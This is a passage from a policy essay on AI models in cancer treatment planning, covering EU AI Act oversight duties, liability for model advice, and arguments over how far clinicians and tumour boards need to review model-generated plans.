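In the European Union, most AI medical devices, including decision support software, need approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products before they go on sale. The law firm Taylor Wessing says this automatically makes them high-risk systems under the AI Act. Their developers will have duties covering data quality, logging, accuracy and human oversight. Article 14 of the Act requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output. One trained clinician could satisfy this requirement.

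These duties don't apply to medical devices yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them by a year, to 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards were late. Only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament keeps up to date.

Some software will be exempt from these duties for longer. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that a developer that has lawfully put a system on the market before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new obligations, as long as the design does not change significantly. A hospital could buy a system in late 2028 that has never had to meet the oversight rules. The exemption also gives developers a reason to delay major improvements,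 which is a drawback because old models are often much worse than new ones.

The rules may change again before they take effect. The regulation lets the European Commission limit particular duties where medical device law already gives equal protection. The Commission has also proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI. The European Parliament aims to vote on its position early in 2027, according to the Council of the EU. The industry group MedTech Europe sees this revision as its main chance to end the parallel requirements. Hospitals can expect some duty of human oversight but don't yet know which law will define it.

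American and European regulators classify software largely by its intended purpose, so a doctor who pastes a case summary into a general-purpose chatbot, as most researchers in the concordance studies did, may not be using a medical device. In that case, whether anyone checks the plan properly depends on the doctor and the hospital.

### Who is liable

Blakely told the oncology panel that she considers herself responsible for any order with her name on it. She did not know whether the software's maker would share the liability, and called the situation "the wild, wild west". Larry Bilbrey of OneOncology said his organisation had recently signed a contract with Anthropic, the developer of Claude, under which Anthropic has no liability. If such terms spread, practices and doctors will bear more of the risk, although a contract between two companies does not necessarily stop an injured patient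 from suing either of them.

*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing health care providers want the opposite. They ask the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. Both sides want someone else to be liable, but the providers have a point. A developer can test a model on thousands of cases, whereas a single practice would take years to notice an error that affects one patient in 500. But the developer can't know that a doctor left a patient's breathlessness out of the summary. It would make sense for developers to be responsible for how well the model uses the information it receives, and for clinicians to be responsible for the information they supply and the treatment they give.

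In a negligence case, a court generally asks whether the doctor acted as a reasonably competent colleague would have done. A doctor who follows a model's bad advice when such a colleague would have rejected it can't expect to escape liability by blaming the model. A doctor who overrides a model's good advice is probably fairly safe from liability today if the decision was otherwise reasonable, because using a model to choose cancer treatment isn't yet standard practice.

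This could change if doctors routinely use models. The models' advice would stay in the record, and a lawyer could show the court what the doctor had ignored. Doctors might then follow a plan they believed to be wrong because departing from it felt riskier. Writing down the reason for an override, such as "Wife depends on him; cannot travel daily", would reduce this danger because a court and the next clinician could see why the doctor made the decision.

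### The case for keeping a clinician in charge

Maurie Markman, an oncologist at City of Hope in California, defends human control most firmly among the clinicians cited here. In *How AI Could Help Doctors Across the Cancer Care Team* (Markman, 2026), he compares a model to a "curbside opinion", the informal advice a doctor gets from a colleague. The model might remind the doctor that the patient had a heart attack a year ago, or suggest a genetic test. He completely rejects letting the model decide, which he calls "cognitive surrender". He argues that the patient and family trust the doctor, who has to look the patient in the eye and answer the question.

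Markman's argument from trust supports leaving the decision to a doctor who knows the patient, who may not be the oncologist. He says patients often take cancer questions to a family doctor they have known for 25 years or more, because they have known the oncologist for only six months. The same argument gives little support to a tumour board, since most of its members never meet the patient.

Verghese and colleagues argue for examining the patient, Weiner and colleagues for asking about the patient's life, and Kohane for checking whose priorities the advice reflects. Blakely and Indurlal argue that someone has to answer for the result, which in practice means the clinician whose licence is at stake.

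### The case for a narrower human role

Critics of universal human review can cite the Split study, in which GPT-5-Thinking's plans scored at least as well as the tumour board's. If the model's plan for a routine patient is as good as the board's, it is hard to justify having 15 people meet to confirm it. But the result is weak evidence about frail patients, and a plan that scores well may not lead to a good outcome.

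Physician review can also make a plan worse. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, physicians would have scored higher by accepting all of CORA's answers than they did by choosing when to overrule it. If a mistake can't be undone, the last check should go to whoever makes the fewest mistakes, which in this experiment was the model. The permanence of cancer treatment, which the lung cancer article cites in favour of human responsibility, therefore doesn't settle who should decide. The experiment's result applies only to reviewers who read the file without meeting the patient, as many tumour board members do.

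A third argument concerns patients without a specialist. Markman says that most doctors who ask AI tools about cancer are not oncologists. Without a model's advice, their patients may get only a family doctor's unaided opinion, and the poll respondents who could not afford a provider may get no advice at all. A rule that only specialists may plan treatment does not help these people unless they can also get access to one. But they are also the least likely to have someone to notice a bad plan, and the Nairobi trial found no clear reduction in treatment failure when clinicians with limited training used a model.

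The last argument is that if technology removes a limit, that limit can't justify a permanent rule. The FDA's discussion paper mentions two studies that take this argument further. RAPS reports that they propose regulating generative AI by its competence, with something like licensing examinations, supervised practice, periodic reassessment and public reporting. A model could gain independence as a junior doctor does, by doing well under supervision.

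The comparison with a junior doctor has weaknesses. A developer can replace a model overnight, so it would have to be reassessed after each significant update. A model may also be good at diagnosing a disease but bad at recognising when it needs to ask a question, whereas doctors who can do the first can usually do the second. The Chamber of Commerce similarly objects to the word "competency" because it suggests a general ability like a human's. The Chamber would instead test specific tasks, including gathering relevant information and recognising when to involve somebody else. For cancer treatment, testing those two tasks would be more informative than using another set of complete case summaries.

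### Which reasons would survive a better model

Several reasons for human control depend on what models can do now. These reasons would no longer apply if a model could examine patients as well as a doctor, ask about their lives and weigh each answer properly. Until then, they support having one competent person examine and question the patient in person. They don't require an oncologist or a board meeting. A nurse who visited the constructed patient at home might learn more than a whole board about whether he could manage thirty hospital trips.

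The best current reason to have a board is that specialists can correct one another, which matters most when the specialties disagree or the record is complicated. This supports reviewing selected cases, which the five British professional bodies have already asked for because of time constraints.

Selecting cases for the board from the written summary would repeat the problem of missing context. A patient with a small tumour and a standard stage looks routine on paper even if he can't leave his wife alone for an hour. Someone who has met the patient should therefore be able to send any case to the board. A model could also refer a case when it detects a gap or a conflict, but the lack of a referral from the model should not be enough to keep a case off the list.

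Even if models planned perfectly, surgeons, radiotherapists and oncologists would still have to agree on dates, doses and who looks after the patient between treatments. Boards may help most with this, as Keating and colleagues' results suggest, though a good coordinator might get the same agreement without discussing every patient in a meeting.

The patient would also still have to consent to treatment, however accurate the plan. A better model might explain surgery and chemoradiation more patiently than a busy doctor, and it could ask him how much breathlessness he would accept, but it could not consent for him. The need for consent supports a conversation in which he can ask questions and refuse, but gives little support to a board that meets without him. If he understands both plans and prefers the model's, his right to choose is no reason to overrule him.

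The people who deliver the treatment must also be willing to deliver it. A surgeon who believes an operation will kill the patient should not perform it just because a model recommends it. As long as humans operate and prescribe, at least one clinician needs to understand the plan well enough to judge whether to refuse it, which requires more than signing it.

Accountability is harder to assign. Patients need someone who can explain what happened, put it right if possible and compensate them for negligence. A clinician can explain, but a hospital or developer may be better able to pay and to fix a fault that affects thousands of patients. The need for accountability therefore doesn't prove that a doctor must check every plan. If the law does hold a doctor responsible, the doctor needs the time, information and authority to change the plan, otherwise the responsibility is only nominal. A board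 that has only a few minutes for each patient would struggle to provide these conditions.

Chandak and colleagues warn of a monoculture. As models improve, more hospitals might come to rely on the same one, which could strengthen the case for human control. An independent second opinion, from a clinician or a different model, would preserve an alternative without requiring a board for every patient.
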